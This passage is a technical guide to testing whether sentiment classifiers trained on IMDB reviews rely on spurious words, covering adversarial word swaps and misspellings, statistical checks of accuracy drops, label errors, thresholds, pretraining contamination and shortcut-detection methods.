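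The high percentages are less alarming than they look, because the test counts a success if it finds even one vulnerable neighbour among many. In the three-word example, "film" has an invented weight of 0.1 and "movie" has −0.2, so swapping them flips the label whenever the other words' weights add up to between −0.1 and 0.2. Few sentences fall in this narrow range by chance, but a search that can change several other words will often find one that does. Almost any classifier that gives the two words even slightly different weights will therefore fail the test.

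Some of the swaps also change the sentiment for human readers, and some, such as "unhealthy" for "bad", are odd in a film review. When Zhang and colleagues asked people to label the sentences, the label stayed the same after the synonym swap for 85% of the original sentences and 71% of the vulnerable ones.

The double perturbation experiment did not use IMDB, but its argument about neighbours also applies to longer reviews. The argument does not invalidate the certified accuracy of 74.2%. Jia and colleagues drew their 1,000 reviews at random, so about the same share of new IMDB reviews from the same source should have a proof, give or take three points for sampling error. The double perturbation selects sentences because they are vulnerable, so its success rate does not estimate how often new reviews will be vulnerable.

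### Misspellings

A misspelling such as "supurb" is clear to readers but can hide an opinion word from a classifier with a fixed vocabulary. *Breaking BERT* (2025) reports that the DeepWordBug misspelling test lowered accuracy on IMDB from 87% to 26%. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps, had an 86.7% success rate against an LSTM on IMDB and changed 6.9% of the words.

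A word has far more possible misspellings than synonyms. Changing or dropping one letter in "superb", or swapping two neighbouring letters, gives 161 different spellings, while the genetic search considers at most eight synonyms for a word. Jia and colleagues note that interval bounds could in principle cover misspellings, but the larger number of options per word would make the intervals wider.

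A spelling checker can correct many misspellings before the text reaches the classifier. If the finished system will include a checker, the test should too, because otherwise it measures a weakness that users won't encounter. A checker doesn't change correctly spelled synonyms, and it can introduce errors by "correcting" an actor's name. Random typing errors are the better test of everyday use, while misspellings found by searching for ones that change the classifier's prediction show how vulnerable it is to deliberate attack.

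### Language models as classifiers and as paraphrasers

Newer work, such as *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), has turned to prompted language models, which the older searches don't fit well. TextFooler ranks words by small changes in probability, but a prompted model may return only "positive" or "negative". TextFooler also used an average of 1,134 queries per IMDB review against BERT, so testing 1,000 reviews would take over a million calls. For comparing several models, a fixed set of rewordings with human-checked labels needs fewer calls and gives every model the same texts, although it won't find each model's worst case.

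*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) tested one-synonym changes on just one negative text, in 12 versions. It reports that the changes fooled an IMDB-trained BERT 91% of the time and RoBERTa 8.3% of the time (one error), and never fooled DistilBERT. This test is too small to justify choosing DistilBERT over BERT.

A language model can also generate test examples by paraphrasing whole sentences instead of swapping words. The results usually read far more naturally than word swaps, but it is harder to be sure that the sentiment is unchanged. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) found that paraphrasing tended to lower the accuracy of fake-news classifiers. Many of the paraphrases had shifted in sentiment even though an automatic measure rated them as very similar to the originals. Such a shift matters more in a sentiment test, where it can change the correct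 answer.

Asking another language model to check the paraphrases only partly solves this. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests a different kind of system with paraphrased instructions, reports that common definitions of a paraphrase were too broad for a model to apply reliably. It therefore rewrote the checking instructions, accepted only paraphrases with the top score of 5, filtered out distant ones separately, and compared the results with human judgements. A person still has to check the sentiment of paraphrased film reviews, as with automatic edits that reverse the label, because a paraphrase can keep the plot details and still change "superb" to "adequate".

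## Checking that a measured drop is real

A classifier's accuracy on edited or unfamiliar reviews can fall for reasons other than vocabulary. The test set may be too small, the training run may have been unlucky, the labels may be wrong, or the decision threshold may be badly placed. A language model may also have been trained on the test reviews. A tester can check for each of these problems, mostly by saving the classifier's prediction for every review instead of only its average score.

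### Sampling error on 488 reviews

A different sample of 488 reviews would have given somewhat different scores. For an accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ reviews, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the accuracy that the classifier would have on an unlimited supply of similar reviews.

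In the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, BERT scored 87.4% on the original reviews, with a standard error of 1.50 points, and 82.2% on the revisions, with a standard error of 1.73. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the drop would be $\sqrt{1.50^2+1.73^2} = 2.29$ points, giving the 5.2-point drop a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 9.7 points. By the same calculation, the SVM's fall from 80.0% to 51.0% is 29 points, plus or minus 5.7, which is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of reviews.

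The two scores aren't independent, because each revision shares most of its text with an original. A paired calculation takes account of this by using the pairs in which the classifier labels only one version correctly. Let $n_{10}$ be the number of pairs with only the original right, and $n_{01}$ the number with only the revision right. The drop is $(n_{10}-n_{01})/n$, and its standard error is

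$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_{10}+n_{01}-\frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the edits made no difference to accuracy, each of these pairs would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a tossed coin. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_{10}-n_{01})^2}{n_{10}+n_{01}}$$

and a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

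The published figures for the expert contrast set are just detailed enough to reconstruct the counts, give or take a review. Gardner and colleagues reported accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% and a consistency of 77.8%, which gives roughly this table for BERT:

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 381 | 77 |
| Original wrong | 30 | 0 |

The statistic is $47^2/107 = 20.6$, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paired interval is 9.6 ± 4.1 points, slightly wider than the ±3.9 from the independent calculation. Pairing narrows the interval only when a classifier tends to fail on both versions of the same review, and this one almost never did. A paired test is appropriate here because it gives the right interval, which may not be the narrower one.

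Even without the counts, the two averages limit how wide the interval can be. For BERT's 5.2-point drop on the crowd's revisions, it extends between 2.0 and 4.9 points to each side, depending on how the errors are distributed, so the drop is statistically significant either way. The interval for the 1.9-point drop that Bae and colleagues found for RoBERTa-large could extend as little as 1.2 points to each side or as much as 3.3, so the individual predictions are needed to tell whether that drop is statistically significant.

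### Comparing two classifiers

Pairing usually helps more when two classifiers label the same reviews, because good classifiers tend to make many of the same mistakes. *Cold Case* (2019) found that a paired comparison on handwritten digits could detect a difference in error rate of 0.04 percentage points, about a tenth of the smallest difference detectable with separate error bars. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) also recommends McNemar's test over a comparison of two proportions, and notes that the MLxtend software library implements it.

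The formula above becomes unreliable when the classifiers disagree on only a few reviews. *Comparison of ontology alignment systems across single matching task* (2017) gives a minimum of 25 disagreements. With fewer, the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For example, Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, compared two linear classifiers on 7,766 news articles. They disagreed on only 19, with one classifier right on 8 and the other on 11. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven 65% of the time, so the result doesn't justify calling either classifier better.

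A test can also be too small to detect a real difference. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the 1,821 test sentences of SST-2 gave 80% power only for improvements of at least 1.02 points over the best model of the time. The improvements that papers claimed on SST-2 averaged 0.57 points. With 488 reviews, and two classifiers that are both right or both wrong on 90% of them, 80% power requires a difference of about four points. The paper also notes that when a small test does detect a significant difference, the measured difference tends to be larger than the true one. A training method that gains three points on the revised reviews therefore needs a larger or second test before anyone relies on the figure.

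### Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning involves chance, so two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different classifiers if they use different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists three sources of randomness: the initial weights of the layer that produces the label, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The results table of Kaushik and colleagues has one score per classifier and no measure of spread, so it doesn't show how much of BERT's 5.2-point drop depends on the seed.

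Some of the spread between runs does not reflect differences in classifier quality. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-base many times to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of its error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 points on an unlimited test set. Most of the spread came from which borderline sentences each run happened to get wrong, and the sampling error already includes this. For BERT-large, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some runs did produce worse classifiers.

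The spread can be much larger on shifted data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on language inference and got scores that were similar on the ordinary test set but varied widely outside it. In a newer experiment on Verma's news articles, DistilBERT's average precision (a measure of ranking explained below) over five seeds was 1.0000 on ordinary test articles, with no visible spread. On articles about new topics it was 0.8610, with a standard deviation of 0.0567. The extra runs are therefore worth doing even when in-distribution accuracy is stable.

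The number of runs to report depends on the size of the effect. Howard and colleagues found a standard deviation of about one point for RoBERTa-base on the edited reviews. With that spread, the average of five runs is accurate to within about 1.2 points, ten runs to 0.7 and thirty to 0.4. Five runs are enough to establish that a five-point drop isn't due to the choice of seed. To detect a one-point difference between two training methods, a tester needs at least ten runs of each. More runs don't reduce the sampling error, though, because every run uses the same 488 reviews.

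The tester should choose the seeds in advance and report all of them. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that the best of many runs scored substantially higher than a single run could be expected to, especially on small datasets, so a paper that reports only its best run overstates how well the method performs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found no seed that did consistently better across two collections of language tasks, despite a common belief that 42 is a good choice.

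Repeated fine-tuning runs still start from the same pretrained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in how well fine-tuned models generalised. This doesn't matter for measuring how one downloaded model behaves, but a general claim that one type of model is more robust than another should rest on several separately pretrained models where they exist.

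### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Readers disagree with the labels of some IMDB reviews. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to flag 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews as probably mislabelled, then showed each one to five crowd workers. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. A majority chose the opposite label for only 173 of these, and the other 552 had no majority. The true rate is probably higher, since nobody checked the reviews that the classifier didn't flag. Some of the disputed labels may accurately record a score that the text doesn't convey. A classifier that always agreed with the majority of readers would be marked wrong on at least the 173 reviews, so it would score at most 99.3%.

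The 488 reviews behind the edited sets come from IMDB's other half. If the error rate is the same there, about 14 of them have a doubtful label. When a positive review is labeled negative, a classifier that correctly predicts positive is marked wrong, which lowers the score on the originals and makes the drop look smaller. An edit that fails to reverse the sentiment lowers the score on the revisions and makes the drop look larger.

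A short calculation shows how many failed edits it would take to produce a drop on their own. Suppose a classifier's real accuracy is $a$ on both versions, and a share $f$ of the edits failed. On those reviews it will be right only when it misreads the text, so the apparent drop is

$$f\,a - f\,(1-a) = f\,(2a-1)$$

For BERT, with $a = 0.874$, failed edits would explain the whole drop of 5.2 points only if 7% of the edits, or 34 reviews, had failed. That is a lot, because Kaushik and colleagues had already removed the failures they found, about 2% of all revisions. Explaining the SVM's drop this way would require nearly half the edits to have failed, which is far too many to be plausible. But for RoBERTa-large, about ten failed edits would account for the whole drop of 1.9 points. There seems to be no published count of the failures still in the crowd-made set.

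On the expert set, people were only 0.4 points less accurate on the edits than on the originals. But Gardner and colleagues tested people on as few as 100 reviews of each kind, which gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so the expert edits could still be noticeably harder or noisier.

A tester can check the labels by asking two or three people to label the reviews that the classifier got wrong, without telling them its predictions or the original labels. They should also label a random sample of the reviews it got right, because correcting only the apparent mistakes can raise the classifier's accuracy but never lower it. Deleting every review that an algorithm flags as possibly mislabelled has a similar bias, because it removes many difficult reviews whose labels are correct. In the IMDB test set, crowd workers upheld the original label for 585 of the 1,310 flagged reviews.

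### A misplaced threshold

Most classifiers give each review a score between 0 and 1 and label it positive if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5. Suppose three favourable restaurant reviews get scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and three unfavourable ones get 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels all six negative, so its accuracy is 50%. But every favourable review scored higher than every unfavourable one, so a threshold of 0.3 would raise the accuracy to 100%.

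The usual measure of ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive review $x^+$ gets a higher score $s$ than a randomly chosen negative one $x^-$:

$$AUC = \Pr\big(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\big)$$

It is 1 in this example, and random scores would give 0.5. It doesn't depend on the threshold or on the proportions of positive and negative reviews.

Verma's audit shows how far the two kinds of failure can diverge. It tested classifiers that distinguish fake from real news articles, rather than classifiers trained on film reviews. Verma trained them on some topics, tested them on others, and compared the results with those from an ordinary random split. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the ordinary test set but only 11.9% of the articles on new topics. $F_1$ combines precision (the share of articles labelled fake that are fake) with recall (the share of fake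 articles that the classifier finds). Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each fake article when articles are ranked from highest to lowest score.

| Measure | Linear, ordinary test | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, ordinary test | DistilBERT, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ at the deployed threshold | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 |
| $F_1$ at the best threshold | 0.9918 | 0.8887 | 0.9997 | 0.8023 |
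| $F_1$ with the share of fakes restored | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9993 | 0.6886 |
| Average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 1.0000 | 0.8711 |
| AUC | 0.9995 | 0.9872 | 1.0000 | 0.9654 |

The linear classifier's $F_1$ fell by 18.4 points at the deployed threshold. When Verma removed real articles at random until fakes again made up 46.1%, the fall was only 4.8 points. DistilBERT's $F_1$ collapsed because it labelled nearly everything fake, but it still gave a fake article the higher score in 96.5% of comparisons with a real one. Its $F_1$ on validation articles, which came from the training topics, was 0.9995, so validation did not reveal the problem.

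Worse ranking probably explains only part of the linear classifier's 5.2-point fall in average precision, although Verma attributes all of it to ranking. Average precision also depends on the share of fakes, so a random ranking would score about 0.46 on the ordinary test and 0.12 on the new topics. AUC doesn't depend on that share, and it fell by 1.2 points. Even that drop isn't trivial, since the share of comparisons in the wrong order rose from 0.05% to 1.28%.

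The revised IMDB reviews are split almost equally between positive and negative, so label proportions can't cause a drop there, but a badly placed threshold might. The threshold can't easily explain why naive Bayes scored 42.8% on the revisions, however. If positive reviews generally get higher scores than negative ones, moving the threshold too far makes the classifier give every review the same label, and accuracy on balanced data falls no lower than 50%.

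AUC over the whole set is a better check of whether a threshold could work than comparing scores within pairs, because it compares each positive review with every negative one. Checking only whether the positive version of each review scores higher than its negative version shows whether the classifier responds to the edit, but not whether any threshold would work. In the earlier example, in which "boring" replaces "fantastic" and the untouched words add up to 3, the totals of 4.638 and 0.408 are in the right order, but a threshold between them would mislabel many other reviews.

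For restaurant reviews or tweets, a tester should set aside a few hundred labelled texts from the new source, choose a threshold on those, and measure accuracy on the rest. If this recovers most of the lost accuracy, adjusting the threshold may be enough. If AUC has fallen too, the cause may be the vocabulary or differences in how the sources define their labels. A prompted model that returns only "positive" or "negative" gives no score to which a threshold can be applied, but measuring its accuracy on each label separately will show whether it favours one.

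### Reviews seen during pretraining

A language model's pretraining data may include the test reviews. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes exposure to the text alone from exposure to the text with its label. Both are possible with IMDB, since the website shows a reviewer's score beside the review. A model that has memorised the label can give the right answer without interpreting the text.

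If a model has already seen the original reviews with their labels, the drop can look larger than it is, as it can after fine-tuning on them. But a model that has also seen the revised reviews may do well on both versions and appear robust.

The direct evidence on whether models were trained on IMDB is old and mixed. *Time Travel in LLMs* (2023) compared a model's output with the original text, both when the prompt named the dataset and when it didn't. It concluded from human judgements of the output that GPT-4's training data included IMDB's training half but not its test half, and it found no sign of either half for GPT-3.5. The 488 reviews belong to the training half, so GPT-4 may have seen them before being tested on them. The check used a small sample, and a model can have seen a review without being able to reproduce it. There seems to be no comparable published result on IMDB for models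 from 2025 or 2026.

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, proposed a check that needs only the model's answers, and they included IMDB's test half among their datasets. They took 100 items from a dataset and had GPT-4 write versions with some words replaced by synonyms. The model under test sees the original, three of these versions and a "none of these" option, and has to pick the exact original. Because models favour some answer positions, a preliminary quiz leaves out the original and records how often the model picks each letter. The main quiz then puts the original in positions that the model tends to avoid. If the model picks the original with a frequency of $p_o$, and picked that position with a frequency of $p_e$ in the preliminary quiz, the corrected estimate is

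$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If a model picks the correct answer 60 times out of 100, and picked the same position 10 times in the preliminary quiz, $\kappa$ is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Golchin and Surdeanu would report contamination of between 56% and 60%.

A model might also pick the original because a person's wording sounds different from GPT-4's synonyms. Running the same quiz on reviews written after the model's training data ends would show how often this happens. This control is useful because contamination checks often contradict one another. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) applied five of them to GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3, and the results disagreed too much for all five to be right.

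If the training text is public, the tester can search it for the reviews. OpenAI's developers searched GPT-3's training text internally and counted a test item as contaminated if it shared a run of 13 words with that text. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* reports that GPT-3's scores were only 1–2% lower on the clean items of two benchmarks, but 6% lower on a third, where 94% of the items were contaminated. For a closed model, the newly edited reviews recommended earlier are still the best test.

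The fine-tuning data need a similar but much easier check. In Verma's news corpus, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set until he removed the duplicates. He also trained the classifier on randomly shuffled labels. Its AUC was 0.497, about what guessing would give, which is evidence that the code wasn't leaking the answers.

### An example of a test report

The following report describes an invented test of RoBERTa-base on the expert contrast set. The numbers are made up but consistent with one another.

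| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and training | RoBERTa-base, public checkpoint, fine-tuned on the 1,707 original training reviews; limit of 512 tokens; no review cut off |
| Test data | 488 original reviews and their 488 expert edits, with no exclusions |
| Runs | Ten, with seeds 0 to 9 chosen in advance and all reported |
| Average accuracy | 93.0% on originals (standard deviation 0.4), 87.1% on edits (standard deviation 1.0) |
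| Pairs, seed 0 | Both right 401; only original right 53; only edit right 23; both wrong 11 |
| Drop, seed 0 | 6.1 points, 95% interval 2.7 to 9.6; McNemar statistic 11.8, p = 0.0006 |
| Consistency, seed 0 | 82.2% |
| Ranking, seed 0 | AUC 0.979 on originals, 0.941 on edits |
| Threshold, seed 0 | 0.50; changing it to 0.46, chosen on the 100 expert-edited validation reviews, raises accuracy on edits from 86.9% to 87.3% |
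| Label check, seed 0 | Two people labelled all 64 misclassified edits and 64 others without seeing the predictions; both rejected the given label for 4 of the misclassified edits and 1 of the others |
| Exposure | No test review appears in the fine-tuning data; RoBERTa's pretraining text not searched |
| Files | Code, and the score, prediction and label for every review and seed |

For seed 0, the classifier was correct on 454 of 488 originals (93.0%) and 424 of 488 edits (86.9%). Accepting only the 4 corrections from the label check would raise accuracy on the edits to 87.7%. But the check also rejected 1 label in a sample of 64 edits that the classifier seemed to get right, which suggests about 7 wrong labels among all 424 such edits. Allowing for those as well lowers the estimate to about 86%.

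## Finding which words the classifier relies on

Even if a drop in accuracy remains after these checks, it doesn't show which words the classifier relies on. A word can be correlated with a label in the training reviews without affecting the classifier's predictions. The tester therefore has to look for words that are correlated with one label, set aside those that express an opinion, and remove the rest from some reviews to see whether the predictions change.

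### Words that go with one label

The odds ratio measures how strongly a word goes with a label. Suppose 1,000 invented training reviews divide like this:

| | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "horror" | 60 | 30 |
| Does not contain "horror" | 440 | 470 |

The odds of a negative label are 60 to 30 among reviews with "horror", or 2, and 440 to 470 among the others, or about 0.94. Dividing one by the other gives the odds ratio:

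$$OR = \frac{60/30}{440/470} = \frac{60 \times 470}{440 \times 30} \approx 2.14$$

A value of 1 would mean no association. The table also gives the word's precision, which is the share of reviews containing it that have the label (60 of 90, or 67%), and its coverage, which is the share of reviews with the label that contain it (60 of 500, or 12%). The logarithm of the odds ratio has a standard error of about

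$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{440}+\tfrac{1}{470}} \approx 0.23$$

so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.35 to 3.37.

Rare words can look predictive by chance. A word that occurs in three negative reviews and no positive ones has an infinite odds ratio, but a word equally likely to appear in either class would have all three occurrences in the same class a quarter of the time. Testing 20,000 words at the 5% level could also produce up to 1,000 false alarms. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a system that searches for shortcuts automatically, uses Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would give counts at least as uneven. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns, and repeats the test on held-out texts.

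An odds ratio measures each word separately. If reviews of horror films often contain "stupid", some of the association between "horror" and negative labels may be due to "stupid". A logistic classifier fits all its weights together, which partly separates the effects of the two words. In such a classifier, the presence of a word multiplies the odds of a positive label by $e^{\theta_w}$ when the other words stay the same. The weight of 1.638 for "fantastic" quoted earlier multiplies the odds by about 5.1, and the −2.592 for "boring" divides them by about 13.4. When a classifier only adds up weights, the tester can read each word's contribution from its weight.

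In the linear classifiers trained by Kaushik and colleagues, the words with high weights included "romantic", "life", "my" and "especially" on the positive side, and "horror", "jesus", "script" and "your" on the negative side. They describe these and sixteen others as seemingly irrelevant, and say that editors never changed them when reversing a review's sentiment. That can't be true of "even", which is on the negative list, because a table in the same paper lists it among the words that editors most often removed from negative reviews. "Even" often strengthens a complaint, as in "not even funny". So a heavily weighted word that looks irrelevant in a list may still help to express an opinion in its sentence.

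### Separating opinion words from the rest

People can sort a list of words by hand, but Wang and Culotta automated a first pass in their work on generated counterfactuals. They looked for pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite labels. "Fantastic film" and "Terrible film" make such a pair, which suggests that "fantastic" determines the label.

Wang and Culotta start with words whose weights have an absolute value above about 1. For each sentence containing one of these words, they remove the word and use BERT to represent the remainder as a list of numbers. They then search the sentences with the opposite label, each with a heavily weighted word of its own removed, for the most similar remainder. For each word, they keep the best match across all the sentences that contain it. If the similarity is above 0.95, they treat the word as a likely causal feature, meaning one that determines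 the label when all else is equal.

In Amazon reviews of Kindle books, "free" is associated with negative labels because of sentences like "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Replacing "boring" with "interesting" reverses the sentiment of that sentence, but no ordinary replacement for "free" would. When Wang and Culotta compared the scores with a person's judgements, words with very high scores were very likely to be opinion words, while words with large weights sometimes were not. But the method missed many opinion words, because a limited training set often contains no close match.

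Some of the similarity scores are odd. With the opinion words removed, "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" differ only in the article, but their score of 0.977 is lower than the 0.998 for "It was a boring read" and "The book was great and long", which have much less in common. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore not a strict test of whether two sentences match.

The method can also count a shortcut as a causal word, because Wang and Culotta cut the reviews into sentences and gave each sentence the label of its review. Suppose a negative review contains "This is a horror film" and a positive one contains "This is a romantic film". The labels are opposite and the other words are identical, so the method would count both "horror" and "romantic" as causal. Such cases may be uncommon, since Wang and Culotta checked 500 sentences and found that 484 had the right label. But the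 method keeps only the best match for each word, so one bad pair is enough to misclassify a word. Someone still has to read the matched sentences before using the list.

### Training on reviews with the edited passages removed

The crowd-revised reviews allow a test that doesn't require a list of words. Kaushik and colleagues took the original training reviews and deleted the passages that editors had changed. The remaining text fits either label because it appears in both the original and the revision. They trained classifiers on this text with the original labels and tested them on complete original reviews.

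| Classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| SVM | 57.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 59.1 |
| Bi-LSTM | 60.2 |
| ELMo | 50.3 |
| BERT | 49.2 |

With 488 test reviews, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.3 points. The accuracies of the SVM, naive Bayes and the Bi-LSTM are each more than three standard errors above 50%, so these models learned something from the unedited text. BERT's accuracy of 49.2% is indistinguishable from random guessing, although Kaushik and colleagues describe it as worse.

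Editors also left some real opinion unchanged, so the text that revealed the label was not necessarily made up of shortcuts. The eight to ten points of accuracy above guessing therefore come from some mixture of genre words, names and leftover opinion.

The experiment also doesn't rule out that BERT uses shortcuts. It shows that fine-tuning BERT on 1,707 incomplete reviews failed to produce a useful classifier of complete ones. BERT fine-tuned on complete reviews may have learned different things. To measure what that classifier relies on, a tester should train it on complete reviews and delete the edited passages from the test reviews. If it still predicts the original label much more often than half the time, it must be using the text that the editors left alone.

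### Editing a word out and measuring the change

A more direct test is to edit one suspected shortcut out of a sample of reviews while keeping the sentiment the same. For example, "horror film" can become "crime film" or just "film", but it should not become "romantic film", which would introduce another suspected shortcut. The tester then compares the classifier's predictions for each original review $x_j$ and its edited version $x_j'$.

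The flip rate is the share of the $n$ pairs in which the predicted label $\hat{y}$ changes. The mean change in probability uses $p$, the probability that the classifier gives to the label associated with the word:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat{y}(x_j') \neq \hat{y}(x_j)}{n}, \qquad \overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(p(x_j')-p(x_j)\big)$$

Here are five invented reviews, with the probability of a negative label before and after the tester replaces "horror":

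| Review | Before | After | Change | Label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 | No |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.41 | −0.21 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.47 | −0.08 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.12 | No |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 | −0.03 | No |

The flip rate is 40%, and the mean change is −0.092, or about nine percentage points. With only five pairs, even a change this large is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (a paired t-test gives $t = -2.66$, and the threshold is −2.78). A real test might use a few hundred pairs.

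The flip rate depends heavily on how many reviews are close to the threshold. Review 4 changed by more than review 3, but only review 3 changed its label. The change in probability becomes very small when the classifier is confident. Suppose "horror" contributes 1 to a logistic classifier's total in favour of a negative label. If the total is 1, removing the word lowers the probability of a negative label from 0.73 to 0.50. If the total is 5, removing it lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.982. The word has the same weight in both cases, and the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall by exactly 1 each time, so they are worth reporting as well.

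Some predictions will change after any edit, even replacing "Sunday" with "Monday", so the tester can make an equal number of such edits as a baseline. If these flip 2% of predictions and replacing "horror" flips 5%, only the extra three percentage points are evidence that the classifier uses "horror". The tester can also add "horror" to reviews that don't mention a genre, which helps when few reviews contain the word.

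### Scores written into the reviews

Reviewers often include their score in the text, and there is good evidence that a strong classifier uses it. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) searched for small edits that change the predictions of a RoBERTa-large classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB. MiCE calculates how sensitive the prediction is to each token, hides the most sensitive tokens, and has a second model, T5, fill the gaps with text that suits the opposite label. It repeats this with different amounts of hidden text, looking for the smallest edit that changes the prediction.

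One reviewer praised a wartime film for its "outstanding acting abilities", called it fun, and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed only the score, to "4/10", and RoBERTa-large then labelled the review negative.

Ross and colleagues checked whether this was typical. They took 902 reviews for which a very small edit was enough, and compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often the token occurred in the reviews. The table lists the five most overrepresented tokens among the removals and the five most overrepresented among the insertions.

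| New prediction | Removed | Inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 |
| Negative | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Four of the five tokens that MiCE removed most disproportionately to get a negative prediction were numerical scores. This makes sense because Maas and colleagues labelled a review positive if the reviewer gave the film at least 7 stars and negative if the reviewer gave it at most 4, so a review containing "7/10" is nearly always labelled positive. A training method that rewards accuracy will give such a token a lot of weight.

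Ross and colleagues suggest that the classifier may ignore the content of a review that contains a score. Their edits don't establish this, because changing 7 to 4 both removes evidence for the original label and adds evidence for the other. A human reader might also hesitate over a favourable review that ends in "4/10". The simplest check is to delete the score. If a favourable review is still classified as positive without its "7/10", the classifier can use the rest of the text, even though a contradictory score would override it. If the prediction changes, the classifier depends on the score.

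MiCE also uses the term "flip rate" differently. It reports a flip rate of 100% on IMDB, meaning that the search always found an edit that changed the prediction. This figure doesn't measure shortcut reliance, because many of those edits also change the review's sentiment.

Comparing MiCE's edits with human ones doesn't establish which words the classifier should use. For 76 reviews in the expert contrast set, Ross and colleagues found that MiCE changed 29.8% of the tokens that the human editors changed. Two crowd workers revising the same review also rarely changed the same places.

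### Planted shortcuts

A test that finds no shortcuts is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many there were to find. Researchers therefore add a shortcut themselves by inserting a token into the training texts so that it appears with a particular label, then reversing the association in the test texts. A classifier that has learned to use the token will do badly on the test texts.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built three versions of this test. In the first, the label determines which token they insert. The token agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in one half of the training data, in 90% of those in the other half, and in none of the test texts. They also corrupted the labels at a rate of 20%, so a classifier that understood every text perfectly would match about 80% of the labels. The token also matches 80% on average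 across the training data. If the text and the token are independent apart from the label, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree, so a classifier can fit the training labels better by using both.

In the second version, a hidden variable influences both the label and the token. In film reviews, this could be a studio that makes mostly horror films and makes them badly. In the third, Grunenwald and colleagues insert nothing and select texts so that an existing feature usually goes with one label, as might happen if somebody collected mainly hostile reviews of horror films. The word is a shortcut in every version, but each would require a different fix to the data.

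One of their three datasets has IMDB in its name, but its task is to distinguish descriptions of thrillers from those of romances. They also kept the pretrained DistilBERT model fixed and trained only a linear layer on top of it. The results therefore don't measure how readily a fully fine-tuned sentiment classifier would learn a planted token, so the experimental design is more useful than the numbers to somebody testing such a classifier.

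A planted shortcut is most useful for checking the editing test itself. The tester trains a second classifier on reviews with a planted token that is associated with the label, then runs the same editing test on it. If reversing the association makes accuracy collapse but removing the token has no measurable effect, the editing test isn't sensitive enough. A negative result for "horror" in the first classifier would then be little evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the word.

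Meaningless tokens are an easy case because they have no other role in the text. Grunenwald and colleagues also used ActorCorr, a dataset in which actors' names serve as shortcuts. They describe these names as semantically loaded and report that their training method needs more careful adjustment when the shortcut has a meaning of its own. Names also make testing harder, because a pretrained model may associate "Seagal" with bad films before fine-tuning on labelled reviews. Replacing the name can therefore change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Using several replacement names, including invented ones, would show how much the prediction depends on the particular actor.

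### The UNMASK test of BERT on IMDB

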